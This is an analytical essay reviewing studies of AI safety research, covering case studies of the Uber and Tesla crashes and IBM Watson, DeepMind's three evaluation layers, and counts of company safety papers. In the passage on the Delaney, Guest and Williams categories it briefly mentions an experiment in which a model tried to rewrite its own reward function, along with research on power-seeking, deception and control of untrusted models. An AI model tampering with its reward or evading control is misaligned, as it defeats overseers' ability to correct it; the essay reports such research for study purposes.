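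For safe exploration, Raji and Dobbe chose two fatal car crashes. In March 2018 an Uber car on a test drive killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and the operator, who should have stepped in, was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour after a trip, but they rarely did. According to Raji and Dobbe, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, blamed the company's inadequate safety culture.

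In the second crash, in Florida in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any time but did nothing. The NTSB named overreliance on automation as a key cause. It also found that detecting contact with the steering wheel was not a good enough way to check whether the driver was paying attention.

The Netflix Prize illustrates side effects. Netflix released customers' viewing data for a competition to improve its recommendations, which led to a class action over the exposure of private records. Raji and Dobbe argue that such harms are often not accidental, because a company may accept harm to other people if the company benefits. They add harms from building AI systems, such as collecting millions of faces without consent, low pay for people who label disturbing images, and the energy used in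 training.

Their example for scalable oversight was IBM's Watson, on which the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so Watson's advice on cancer treatment came from official guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The hospital ended the project before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

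Raji and Dobbe argue that safety research should study mistakes in building and maintaining systems as well as flaws in theory, test its categories against real cases, and give the people affected by a system a say in what counts as safe. They conclude that reports of these failures hardly ever blame a technical malfunction alone.

The cases support this unevenly. Netflix is the weakest, because *Concrete Problems* explicitly left privacy outside its five problems and the harm came from a decision to publish data. The Tesla crash fits distributional shift, which Raji and Dobbe did not test, at least as well as safe exploration. Watson fits scalable oversight closely, since its developers had to use a more easily obtained substitute for the evidence they needed. The Uber case is the hardest to explain using the 2016 list, because the means of oversight existed and the company did not use it.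 Four hand-picked cases also cannot show how often failures have organisational causes.

The cases also make it harder to separate development from deployment. Uber exposed pedestrians in Tempe to its system while still developing it. Watson was never used to treat a patient, but it still failed because its developers could not access the conditions of real use. Both systems failed before full deployment, in ways that laboratory research on the model alone would probably have missed.

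In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) later made the same criticism of a much larger work, the *International AI Safety Report*, from the standpoint of system safety. This branch of engineering looks for the causes of accidents in how machines, people and organisations interact.

### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

System safety also shaped a proposal from inside Google DeepMind. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, argued that tests of a model cannot establish whether it is safe, because harm also depends on who uses it, for what purpose and in what surroundings. They proposed evaluation at three layers, each of which adds more context. Misinformation shows the difference:

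- Capability evaluation tests the system and its technical parts. It can show how often a model produces false statements.
- Human interaction evaluation studies the people who use the system. It can show whether they believe the statements, and whether a warning label helps.
- Systemic impact evaluation studies society, the economy and the natural environment. It can show whether trust in the news falls when such statements become common.

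The layers divide research by subject rather than by timing. Before release, a company can run an experiment with volunteers (human interaction) or forecast effects on employment (systemic impact). After release, outsiders can still test a chatbot's capabilities. Methods at the second and third layers include passive monitoring of real use, staged releases and studies of effects after release, but also laboratory experiments and simulations. A shortage of work at these layers is therefore evidence that researchers neglect context, but only indirect evidence that they neglect deployed systems.

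Weidinger and colleagues reviewed the evaluations that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. A publication qualified if it either provided a set of inputs with a way of scoring the results or applied a method such as red teaming or a user study. It also had to report results for a generative AI system, one that produces text, images, audio or video. They labelled each evaluation by type of output, type of harm and layer.

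In a summary of the review, Google DeepMind (2023) reported that 85.6 per cent of evaluations dealt with capability, 9.1 per cent with human interaction and 5.3 per cent with systemic impact. CREST's *The Growing Importance of AI Evaluation in Addressing Security Risks* reverses the last two figures. DeepMind's own page is the better authority, and the two layers total 14.4 per cent either way.

The capability layer also had gaps. Three-quarters of all evaluations tested text. Only four tested audio, and the group found none for video. Of 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, 17 per cent looked at links between occupations and two genders, while religion, age, disability and social class received little or no attention. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) published a later version of the review, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, which covered more than 200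 evaluations. They again found that most concentrated on the model.

The six-to-one ratio describes what was publicly available in 2023 well, but it measures effort less well. A benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) counts as one evaluation, and so does a study that follows users for months. Weidinger and colleagues did not claim that their collection was complete, and a company's private monitoring of its users could not appear in it. ChatGPT had also been public for less than a year, so researchers had had little time to study effects that build up slowly.

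Computer scientists may also do little research with people, whatever their subject. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* cites a finding that about 9 per cent of papers from 2021 to 2023 at two leading AI conferences, AAAI and NeurIPS, involved human data. This is close to the 9.1 per cent in the DeepMind review. The two figures measure different things, but their similarity suggests that safety researchers may have inherited this habit from their wider field.

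Google DeepMind's summary also assigns responsibility for the three layers. Model developers have the most responsibility for capability, application developers for human interaction, and third parties for systemic impact. On this view, a company that only builds models isn't necessarily failing if it publishes mostly capability research. A company that also runs a popular chatbot has less excuse, because it is also an application developer. Third parties can study systemic impact only if they can get the data.

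### What a defender of the technical lists can answer

The simplest defence is that a list of problems for ML researchers does not have to cover hospital management or labour law. Amodei et al. and Hendrycks et al. also named neighbouring fields, including privacy and fairness, and supported work in them, which answers the charge that they were unaware of social causes. But a funder who treats such a list as covering everything safety requires would still be misled.

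A second defence is that early design matters most. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75 per cent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in development. The estimate dates from a 1984 report on buying military aircraft, so the number may not carry over to chatbots that developers update every few weeks. The reasoning is still sound where later correction is difficult, as with a model whose weights anyone can download. General methods are also easier to reuse in new settings. A robot that has learned not to knock over furniture in an office may need little further training for a factory, whereas lessons from one hospital may not apply to the next.

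Defenders can also use some of the critics' evidence. Tesla's check on drivers was a technical safeguard that worked badly, and engineers can build a better one. Calibrated confidence might also help a driver know when to take over. But engineers can't tell whether a new warning works without watching how tired or bored drivers respond to it, so the technical remedy depends on human interaction research. Weidinger and colleagues accept that technical work is needed too, since they call capability evaluation critical but insufficient.

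The assumption that somebody competent will act on what a monitor reports is harder to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues expected that "high reliability organisations", which run dangerous technology with few accidents, might operate future ML systems, and they designed their monitoring agenda for such operators. Uber had records of how its test drivers behaved, but the managers who could check those records ignored them. A more accurate detector would have improved the records without making the managers use them.

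## Sorting company papers on safe development: Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024

The technical lists recommend problems to work on, but funders also need to know how much work each problem already receives. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) estimated this from papers published worldwide. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covered only three leading companies, whose papers were sorted by hand. Strauss and colleagues later reused part of that dataset, so its limits also affect the debate about pre-deployment and post-deployment research.

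### An earlier count based on citations

Toner and Acharya used the Map of Science, a CSET database that clusters papers by how they cite one another. They looked for clusters in robustness, interpretability and reward learning (where a system learns its objective from people instead of receiving a fixed formula). They used keywords to find 42 candidate clusters, then read titles and checked random samples, dropping any cluster in which fewer than 40 per cent of papers seemed relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers: about 6,150 in robustness, 5,000 in interpretability and 4,040 in reward learning.

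Research in all three areas grew in the second half of the 2010s, but the eight clusters contained less than 1 per cent of the 1.9 million papers in AI clusters. This figure is rough because the clusters include some irrelevant papers and miss relevant ones elsewhere. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, later used a much broader definition of safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 safety articles appeared between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2 per cent of AI research. Because the definitions differ, the two percentages do not show that safety's share doubled.

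Citation clusters also reflect researchers' habits more than safety problems. The largest robustness cluster dealt almost entirely with adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a system fail, such as a stop sign with stickers that software mistakes for a speed limit sign. Much of the reward learning work came from robotics and aimed to make robots more responsive to their users. Toner and Acharya thought this work fit awkwardly under "AI safety".

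### Finding and sorting the company papers

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. They studied "safe AI development", meaning developing systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They did not judge which approaches were most promising, and they warned that their results alone could not identify good funding opportunities.

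Before counting any papers, Delaney, Guest and Williams chose 11 categories based on earlier research agendas (including the 2016 and 2021 lists) and expert advice. They selected Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as arguably the leading developers of advanced AI, which left out Meta, Microsoft and the rest of Google.

The search covered January 2022 to July 2024. The team searched the companies' websites for links to relevant research. They also wrote a program to search arXiv, a preprint server, for papers with safety-related terms in the title and a first author from one of the three companies. They checked the results by hand and put each paper into the single category that fitted best, based on its title and abstract. As a check, they had a language model sort the papers too, and changed some of their own decisions as a result.

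An error in the code dropped papers from the first version, which reported 61 papers and three empty categories. The corrected version, from later in September 2024, has 80 papers and two empty categories. A year later, the study's web page, IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, still gave the old total.

| Category | Papers | Aim of the research |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Train models on people's judgements, even for tasks that people find hard to judge |
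| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Translate a model's weights into concepts that people can understand |
| Robustness | 10 | Keep a system reliable when inputs are unusual or hostile |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Test whether a system has dangerous capabilities or tends to use them harmfully |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Find out whether systems try to gain power or resources, and discourage it |
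| Honest AI | 3 | Make systems report their beliefs and reasoning accurately |
| Safety by design | 2 | Find safer alternatives to deep learning, the method behind today's leading models |
| Unlearning | 2 | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to design a biological weapon |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Build simple models with a known fault, such as deception, in order to study it |
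| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned |

The four largest categories hold 69 of the 80 papers, or 86 per cent, compared with 87 per cent in the first version. The correction affected the smallest categories more, with unlearning going from no papers to two.

### How far to trust the counts

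The largest category, with 31 papers, ranges from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies already use in their products, to debate, a largely untested method in which two copies of a model argue and a person picks the winner. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that bring quick benefits, so some subjects within this category may still be neglected.

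The best-fit rule affects the small categories most. Under power-seeking, for example, the study discusses an experiment where a model tried to rewrite its own reward function, and notes that this work overlaps with model organisms. Moving one paper between the two categories would change their counts from three and one to two each. The count of zero papers for control also depends partly on how work is labelled. One control method uses a weaker, trusted model to check a stronger model's code for backdoors, or hidden ways into a program. The technique resembles earlier work in which models help people judge the output of other models, but that work falls under human feedback.

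The search missed papers too. In the LessWrong forum discussion *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a reader familiar with the interpretability literature estimated that the dataset lacked about half of Google DeepMind's work in that area. One of the study's authors replied that neither search had found the missing papers, and that adding them afterwards would treat the companies inconsistently. The study also accepted each company's own view of what counted as a paper, so it included a collection of short research updates that Anthropic had listed as a paper. Both choices may have exaggerated Anthropic's lead in interpretability, where it wrote 12 of the 17 papers in the first version.

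Counting a paper only if its first author works at the company also changes the totals considerably. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a later count, credits Google DeepMind with 42 papers when it includes only work the company led, and 107 when it includes any paper with an author from the company.

None of these figures measures the papers' quality. *List of AI safety papers from companies 2023 2024* builds partly on the IAPS dataset. Its compiler planned to have researchers score each paper but gave up, largely because scorers would be hard to find.

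### What companies gain from each kind of research

Companies keep some safety research private because publishing it would help competitors or attackers, or because nobody takes the time to write it up. Robustness research is especially likely to stay private, since describing a defence can help people get around it. A category with few published papers may therefore contain more work than it seems to.

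Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives a company might have to do research in each category: improving its reputation with customers and potential staff, complying with regulation, and making its products more useful. They left out the values of employees and managers because they could not tell how these would affect the choice between categories.

Research on human feedback offers all three benefits. It makes a chatbot less likely to insult users or explain how to commit a crime, and much better at doing what users ask. Research on model organisms offers companies little. A company that deliberately builds a deceptive model may alarm the public and give governments a reason to regulate. If one of its products later causes harm, the research could also make negligence easier to prove by showing that the company knew about the fault.

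Delaney, Guest and Williams predicted that companies would continue to do little research on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and that these areas might progress slowly without outside support. Companies have less reason to study multi-agent safety because it can be hard to tell which company is responsible when several companies' systems cause harm together. Safety by design may take many years to pay off, and no well-researched alternative to deep learning exists yet. The team expected companies to do somewhat more on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

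The prediction about control is the hardest to defend. In the LessWrong discussion, another reader asked why control was not among the areas that might depend on outsiders, since it had no papers and few apparent incentives. Delaney, Guest and Williams argue that companies would probably take it up once outsiders had shown that it worked, because it does not conflict with the companies' interests. Control could also let a company deploy a model that it does not fully trust, which may be a stronger incentive than they acknowledge.

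The incentive analysis is informed judgement and hard to test. For interpretability, it suggests that rules requiring AI decisions to be explainable would reward a company that understands its models, but that progress in interpretability could bring such rules sooner, which a company might not want. Since the study doesn't weight these incentives, its analysis is consistent with companies doing either more or less interpretability research.

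Funders also cannot assume that a category needs no outside support because companies already do a lot of work on it. Companies have good reasons to develop safety evaluations, but they also have reasons to make them easy to pass, as do outside testers who depend on companies for work. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommended that governments and philanthropists support evaluation research regardless of how much companies do.

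### What the study left out by design

The study excluded three kinds of research that it called potentially valuable:

- Work on systems already in use, such as "deployment corrections", which are ways to respond when someone finds a danger after release.
- Technical AI governance, which develops tools for carrying out and enforcing rules, including protection against the theft of models.
- Systemic safety, the work on a system's surroundings that the 2021 list also included.

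It also left out the monitoring and evaluation of systems after release. The study therefore cannot show that companies neglect any of these areas.

The study also excluded papers that did not focus on large-scale risks. For example, it did not count Google DeepMind's research on making a model forget data about particular people, because that work concerns privacy. A company could do a lot of work on everyday harms that these figures would not include.

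The study's scope extends somewhat past deployment, however. Most published examples of control involve models already in use, at least by the developer's own staff, so control is partly post-deployment research if deployment includes internal use. This did not affect the 2024 totals because the study found no control papers, but it would affect a repeat that found some.

### The empty categories since 2024

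The counts stop in July 2024, so they are weak evidence of the companies' priorities in 2026. The zero for multi-agent safety was misleading even at the time, because DeepMind had already developed Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation and related behaviour among several AI agents. The search missed such work because the first author was not at DeepMind, the website did not link to the paper, or the title lacked the right keywords.

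Google DeepMind has since published a paper that clearly belongs in the category. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities rather than skill in one area, could first emerge from a group of less capable agents with complementary skills. Most safety research assumes that it will be a single system. Tomašev and colleagues argue that testing each agent separately would not be enough to make the group safe, and they propose keeping agents in controlled virtual economies, where market rules, audits and records of reputation would govern their dealings. One paper does not refute the prediction that companies would do little in this area, and Tomašev and colleagues write that the group scenario has received far less attention than the single-system one.

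*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives another reason to study groups of agents. Capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can still produce disastrous results together, and a group can develop abilities or goals that none of its members has. In IAPS's *Expert Survey*, 53 experts rated the importance and tractability of research areas from a list of 105, and every multi-agent area ranked in the top 30. The rankings don't measure how much of this research companies do.

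There is less evidence about control. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper explicitly framed as control research. *The Guardrail*, a website that collects new safety papers daily and sorts them with a language model, now has AI control as one of its ten categories. The term is clearly more widely used now, but the list of categories doesn't show how many of the papers come from companies.

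## Counting pre-deployment and post-deployment research: Strauss and colleagues, 2025

Strauss and colleagues counted the post-deployment research that Delaney and colleagues had left out, added Meta and Microsoft to the earlier study's three companies, and compared all five with six American universities. They treated alignment and testing as pre-deployment research, and concluded that companies increasingly concentrate on these two topics and publish very little about high-risk areas such as medicine, finance and misinformation.

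The four researchers work at the AI Disclosures Project, part of the Social Science Research Council in New York. The project exists to address harm from the commercialisation of AI, so they probably had a view of companies' incentives before they counted any papers. Their study appeared as a working paper and a preprint in 2025 and in the journal *IEEE Access* in 2026. The journal version has the same totals, but Strauss and colleagues now call the papers research on "risk and reliability" instead of "safety and reliability".

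### Finding the papers

The universities are Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Washington. Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open database of research papers, for work by authors at these universities and the five companies between January 2020 and March 2025. A paper counted as generative AI research if its title or abstract contained one of a few terms, including "language model", "LLM", "GPT", "BERT", "transformer" and "foundation model". After removing duplicates, editorials and corrections, and adding papers from company websites, the researchers had 9,439 papers.

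This filter is broad. BERT is an early language model that researchers mostly use to classify or search text, and a transformer is also a piece of electrical equipment. Some of the 9,439 papers may therefore have little to do with generative AI, which would lower every percentage calculated out of that total.

OpenAlex leaves out papers that companies publish only on their own websites, and it had no Anthropic papers. Strauss and colleagues therefore collected research from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites and added the records that Delaney and colleagues had gathered for those two companies. They counted research blog posts as well as papers, but excluded product promotions, posts that repeated a paper, and system cards, which describe a new system's tests and known risks. They did not search other companies' websites in this way, so a research post about live monitoring could enter the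 dataset if OpenAI wrote it but probably not if Microsoft did.

They then looked for safety research in two steps. First, they kept papers whose title or abstract contained at least one of 23 terms, such as "safety", "privacy", "bias", "evaluation", "testing" and "alignment", which removed roughly half the papers. Second, they used a language model from OpenAI to classify whether each remaining paper actually dealt with safety or reliability, and removed most of them. That left 1,178 papers, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

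The 23 terms include the usual vocabulary of laboratory research, but not "misuse", "misinformation", "persuasion", "sycophancy" or "hallucination". A paper on persuasion would still pass the first step if its abstract also mentioned a risk or an evaluation, as many do. But that step could have removed studies that described systems in use in the language of medicine or psychology, before they reached the language model.

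### The eight categories

The language model put each safety paper into one category, using only its title and abstract. In the full dataset, 92 papers had no abstract. Strauss and colleagues defined the categories as follows.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | Tests, benchmarks and audits of a model's abilities, risks, behaviour and flaws |
| Alignment (pre-deployment) | Making systems helpful, harmless and consistent with what people intend; includes deception, power-seeking and reward hacking |
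| Post-deployment risks and model traits | Effects of AI products on society; addictive, persuasive or sycophantic behaviour in products on the market; commercial incentives built into products; misuse for commercial gain |
| Ethics and bias | Biases that enter models through data, training or alignment; harm to marginalised groups |
| Multi-agent and agentic safety | Risks from systems that act autonomously and from interactions between them |
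| Interpretability and transparency | Explaining how models behave and reach decisions |
| Policy and governance | Laws, standards, company rules and technical disclosures |
| Privacy and security | Malicious use, attacks on AI systems, privacy violations and theft of model weights |

Only two of the eight category names refer to a stage. A paper in any of the other six categories could concern a system before release, in use, or both. For example, a privacy paper could be about a new training method or about what people reveal to a chatbot.

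The post-deployment category is also narrower than its name suggests. Its definition refers to commercial incentives and misuse for commercial gain, so a study of state propaganda written with a chatbot might fit better under privacy and security. The definition therefore includes part of the suspected cause. If companies' deployment research mostly dealt with political misuse, the category would be nearly empty.

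The preprint does not compare the language model's labels with labels chosen by people, so it is hard to tell how accurately the model applied these definitions. Labeling a random sample of 100 of the 1,178 papers by hand would have been enough to estimate a rough error rate. The preprint also names the model inconsistently, as o3-mini in the main text, GPT-4o-mini under a chart and "o4-mini" in the appendix.

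### Dividing the credit

Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues used fractional authorship, which credits each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company receives half a paper and half its citations. Delaney and colleagues would have counted the same paper fully if the first author worked at OpenAI and not at all otherwise. The fractional rule is fairer to collaborations, although it gives equal credit to an author who ran the experiments and one who commented on a draft.

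| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers before adjustment | 383 | 795 |
| Other generative AI papers before adjustment | 2,157 | 6,104 |
| Safety papers after adjustment | 255 | 438 |
| Other generative AI papers after adjustment | 1,272 | 3,140 |
| All papers after adjustment | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Safety share after adjustment | 16.7% | 12.2% |

The rows that the preprint labels "All Generative AI" appear to exclude the safety papers. The two unadjusted figures, 2,157 and 6,104, add up to 8,261, and they reach the total of 9,439 only when the 1,178 safety papers are added. In the adjusted rows, adding the safety papers to the others gives 1,527 for companies (255 + 1,272) and 3,578 for universities (438 + 3,140), which are the totals that the preprint gives elsewhere. Taking the label literally would produce safety shares of 20 per cent for companies and 14 per cent for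 universities, which are both too high.

By the correct figures, companies still devote a larger share of their published generative AI research to safety than universities do. Strauss and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, because they are criticizing the kind of safety research that companies publish.

Google DeepMind (which here includes the rest of Google) also accounts for most of the company total, with 969 of the 1,527 papers, or 63 per cent, after adjustment. Microsoft has 369, Meta and OpenAI have 64 each, and Anthropic has 62. Even a complete change in OpenAI's or Anthropic's priorities would therefore not change the combined percentages much.

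### Citations and changes over time

The companies published fewer papers than the universities but had more influence, measured by citations. Their 1,527 papers had 119,845 citations, an average of 78, while the universities' 3,578 papers had 78,858, an average of 22. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. The companies mostly lose this lead when ranked by number of safety papers, although Google DeepMind still published more than any university.

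Strauss and colleagues also estimated a paper's chance of being among the most cited 1 per cent, taking account of its subject. The chance was about 9 per cent for company papers and at most about 2 per cent for university papers.

A few papers can change the citation totals a great deal. The dataset lacks OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations, and contains only an earlier version with no citations recorded. Including the paper would have raised OpenAI's total for all its generative AI research, which was 17,709, by nearly three-quarters. This would strengthen the finding by widening the companies' lead.

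However, citations measure influence and are a poor guide to how companies divide their effort. Thousands of researchers may cite a training method because they use it, but few have reason to cite a study of one hospital's chatbot. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that citations do not measure originality either, since companies often refine ideas that universities developed.

Strauss and colleagues compared company papers from 2020 to 2022 with those from 2023 to March 2025. Research on alignment and testing grew markedly. Policy and post-deployment risks received little attention in both periods, and research on agent safety was almost absent, even as companies began selling products that act autonomously.

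The first period lasts 36 months and the second 27. Growth is therefore stronger than the totals suggest, and a decline may be weaker. A company that published bias research at a steady rate would have 25 per cent fewer papers in the second period. Published AI research also seems to have declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which according to press reports was holding back papers for competitive reasons. A fall in the number of bias papers could partly reflect the shorter period and the overall decline in publishing.

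Strauss and colleagues report that companies' attention to bias has declined. In their summary, they say that ethics and bias research "now only receives attention from academic researchers". When they discuss the citation data, they make the weaker, safer claim that such work is far more prominent at universities than at companies.

Strauss and colleagues also call bias a "deployment-stage" issue. This is hard to reconcile with their own bias category, which covers biases that enter a model through data, training and alignment, all of which come before deployment. They criticise companies for treating bias as a matter of a model's personality rather than as a practical, statistical problem in real use. That may be a good criticism, but less research on biased training data does not mean less research on systems in use.

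### Where the 4 per cent comes from

The study's best-known figure comes from a separate search. Strauss and colleagues looked for words associated with eight risk areas in the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers, including those the language model had not classified as safety research. The counts below use fractional authorship. The percentages in brackets are shares of the 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

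| Risk area | Examples of search terms | Companies | Universities | Matches that are safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | hospital, clinician, health insurance | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) | 26% |
| Misinformation | disinformation, spam, phishing | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) | 38% |
| Accuracy | hallucinations, coding errors, factual error | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) | 55% |
| Finance | finance, financial | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) | 18% |
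| Disclosure | model cards, audits, testing standards | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) | 85% |
| Behaviour | sycophancy, persuasion, addictive, reward hacking | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) | 38% |
| Commercial | advertisements, marketing, hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) | 28% |
| Copyright | copyright law, dataset licensing | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) | 94% |

The preprint gives totals of 67 company papers (4 per cent) and 217 university papers (6 per cent). The table's rows add up to 70 and 220, perhaps because a few papers match more than one area. The text also gives 57 medical papers from universities, but the table gives 53. Neither discrepancy changes the percentages much.

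The choice of denominator matters much more. Of the 1,527 company papers, 1,272 are not safety papers, and nobody would expect most papers on faster training or better translation to discuss misinformation. Even if all 255 of the companies' safety papers had matched a search term, they would have made up only 17 per cent of the total.

The percentages in the last column allow a rough estimate based on safety papers alone. If they apply equally to companies and universities, about 32 of the company matches are safety papers, or 12 per cent of the companies' 255 safety papers. That share is still low, but it is about three times the published figure. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a post summarising the researchers' study, claimed that 96 per cent of companies' "safety" outputs stop at concerns that arise before deployment. But the 96 per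 cent is a share of all company papers on generative AI, most of which are not about safety.

A matching word is also weak evidence that a paper studies a system in use. A search for "hallucinations" will return papers on laboratory benchmarks that involve no users, and a search for "financial" will return papers about training a model on company accounts. Reward hacking counts as a behavioural risk in this search, but Strauss and colleagues assign it to pre-deployment alignment in their eight categories. Dataset licensing also concerns an earlier stage, when developers gather material for training.

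The search also misses relevant work. None of the listed terms would find a study of students who use a chatbot for homework, unless the abstract also mentioned something like marketing or hallucination. The medical terms do not include "patient", "doctor" or "diagnosis". Strauss and colleagues report that no paper on behaviour covered addiction or relationships with chatbots, but while their terms include "addictive", none cover companionship, loneliness or emotional reliance. The search was therefore unlikely to find such papers, though they may well have been rare before March 2025.

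Some errors raise the estimate and others lower it, so the true share of research on systems in use could be above or below 4 per cent. The table is better evidence that a few named subjects appear rarely in titles and abstracts.

Medicine, misinformation and finance together make up about 4.0 per cent of universities' papers, compared with 1.7 per cent of companies'. In the other five areas together, companies are slightly ahead, at 2.9 per cent compared with 2.2, mainly because they publish more on accuracy. Without accuracy, the two groups are almost equal in the remaining four areas. The counts there are so small that a handful of papers could reverse the order, but there is no sign in them that companies avoid these subjects more than universities do.

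### What the pre-deployment label takes in

The claim also rests on the growth of alignment and testing. Alignment is pre-deployment by definition, because Strauss and colleagues put the deployment stage in the category's name. No paper in that category can count as research on systems in use, even if it studies them.

This affects sycophancy research in particular. The definition of post-deployment risks lists sycophancy, yet the language model put several papers on sycophancy and persuasion, including some well-cited ones, into alignment and other categories. Strauss and colleagues noticed this, so they included behavioural terms in their search. Either label is defensible because sycophancy arises in training and harms users later, but since each paper gets only one label, the post-deployment category loses these papers.

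Testing papers are harder to classify. Strauss and colleagues asked two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, to examine them, and the models found that 15 to 35 per cent dealt substantively with post-deployment issues. OpenAI's model counted papers involving records from running systems, studies of users or live monitoring. Both models left many papers unclassified, and Claude assigned most of these to pre-deployment only when pressed to choose. The range is therefore rough, but the testing category is so large that moving this share could alter the balance between pre-deployment and post-deployment research. If companies had published 100 testing papers and 10 in the post-deployment category, for example, moving 15 to 35 of the testing papers would raise the post-deployment total to between 25 and 45.

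Strauss and colleagues reply to some of these papers that tests "in the wild" try to predict how a model will behave in use, but researchers build them from known failures and label every item in advance. The next model has probably also been trained on the data, so the tests reveal little about new kinds of misuse. This is a fair criticism of the tests' usefulness, but it does not make them laboratory research, because a benchmark built from real failures uses evidence from deployment, even if that evidence is old.

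The preprint also presents its results as confirming those of Delaney and colleagues and of Toner and Acharya. But neither earlier study compared the amounts of pre-deployment and post-deployment research, so neither can confirm a shift away from deployment.

### Research that never becomes a paper

The dataset omits much of what companies know about their systems in use. System cards are the clearest example, because Strauss and colleagues excluded them from the count but used them as evidence that companies recognise the risk of persuasion. The exclusion is reasonable because a company writes a system card to accompany a product and may describe its methods too briefly for anyone to repeat them. However, the count therefore covers only publishable research and misses a major place where companies report safety tests.

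Reports on misuse raise the same difficulty. In April 2025 Anthropic described how people had used its Claude models for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake accounts that spread political messages. Strauss and colleagues cite this report to argue that companies know about real harms and do not research them enough. The report came out just after their dataset ends, so they had no reason to count it. Still, finding those accounts required studying a system in use, and a company can do a lot of this work without producing a paper that OpenAlex would index.

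Strauss and colleagues treat another Anthropic study from the same month as a sign that companies are preoccupied with the "values" of their models. That subject may look speculative to critics, but the study analyses real-world interactions with a language model, according to its full title.

The count of papers on filters and moderation is more persuasive. Strauss and colleagues found only four among the 9,439 papers in the database, although nearly every public chatbot depends on such safeguards. Judging by their titles, two concern Google's advertisements, one discussions in open-source software projects and one toxic content in general. None is obviously about filtering a chatbot's answers. The search could have missed several times as many papers and the subject would still look neglected in public research.

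### Which findings hold up

The most secure finding is that company safety research is more influential than university research. It does not depend on the stage labels, and the largest known omission means the difference is underestimated. The growth in alignment and testing is probably also real, because it appeared in a shorter period and at a time when companies seem to have been publishing less overall. Some of that growth could reflect fashionable terminology, if researchers now describe as "alignment" what they would once have called fine-tuning.

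Public research on several important uses of AI seems scarce, at universities as well as companies, but the figures cannot show how scarce. They also do not support the claim that only one company paper in 25 studies a deployed system. A decline in companies' research on bias is plausible, but its size is uncertain, and no one should count it as a decline in post-deployment research without checking what the papers studied.

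The study's biggest gap is that it does not directly measure whether research is pre-deployment or post-deployment. Two readers could take a random sample of the 255 company papers and, in a few weeks, record separately when the harm arises, when the proposed safeguard acts and whether the evidence comes from real use. Their rate of disagreement would show how clear the categories are.

### Commercial incentives and existential risk

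Strauss and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern. In the abstract of their working paper, they write that commercial pressures and concern about existential risk (the risk of humanity being wiped out or its future permanently ruined) have taken precedence over issues such as bias. The preprint discusses both explanations in its text but not in its abstract, and the journal's abstract includes them again.

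The commercial explanation is that research on deployed products could hurt the companies that sell them. Records of real use could reveal bias, leaks of private information or manipulation of users. Publishing these findings might drive away customers, invite regulation or give evidence to people suing the companies. Companies also compete to make their products engaging, and an honest study of whether a product is too engaging could count against the features that earn money. Alignment research carries fewer of these risks, and it makes products more useful.

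Strauss and colleagues partly attribute the focus on pre-deployment research to researchers' beliefs about existential risk. They trace alignment and evaluation research to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about unlikely but catastrophic outcomes from very capable AI. If the danger comes from the model itself, it makes sense to study the model on its own before release. They argue this outlook spread through companies and later reached universities through research centres at Berkeley and Stanford. They also contrast OpenAI's recent work with its 2019 and 2022 studies of how to release language models and what it had learned about their misuse.

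Publication counts cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both predict more alignment papers, more tests and fewer studies of users. A company that wants reliable products will work on training methods, and so will one that fears losing control of a future system. A single research team may have both reasons.

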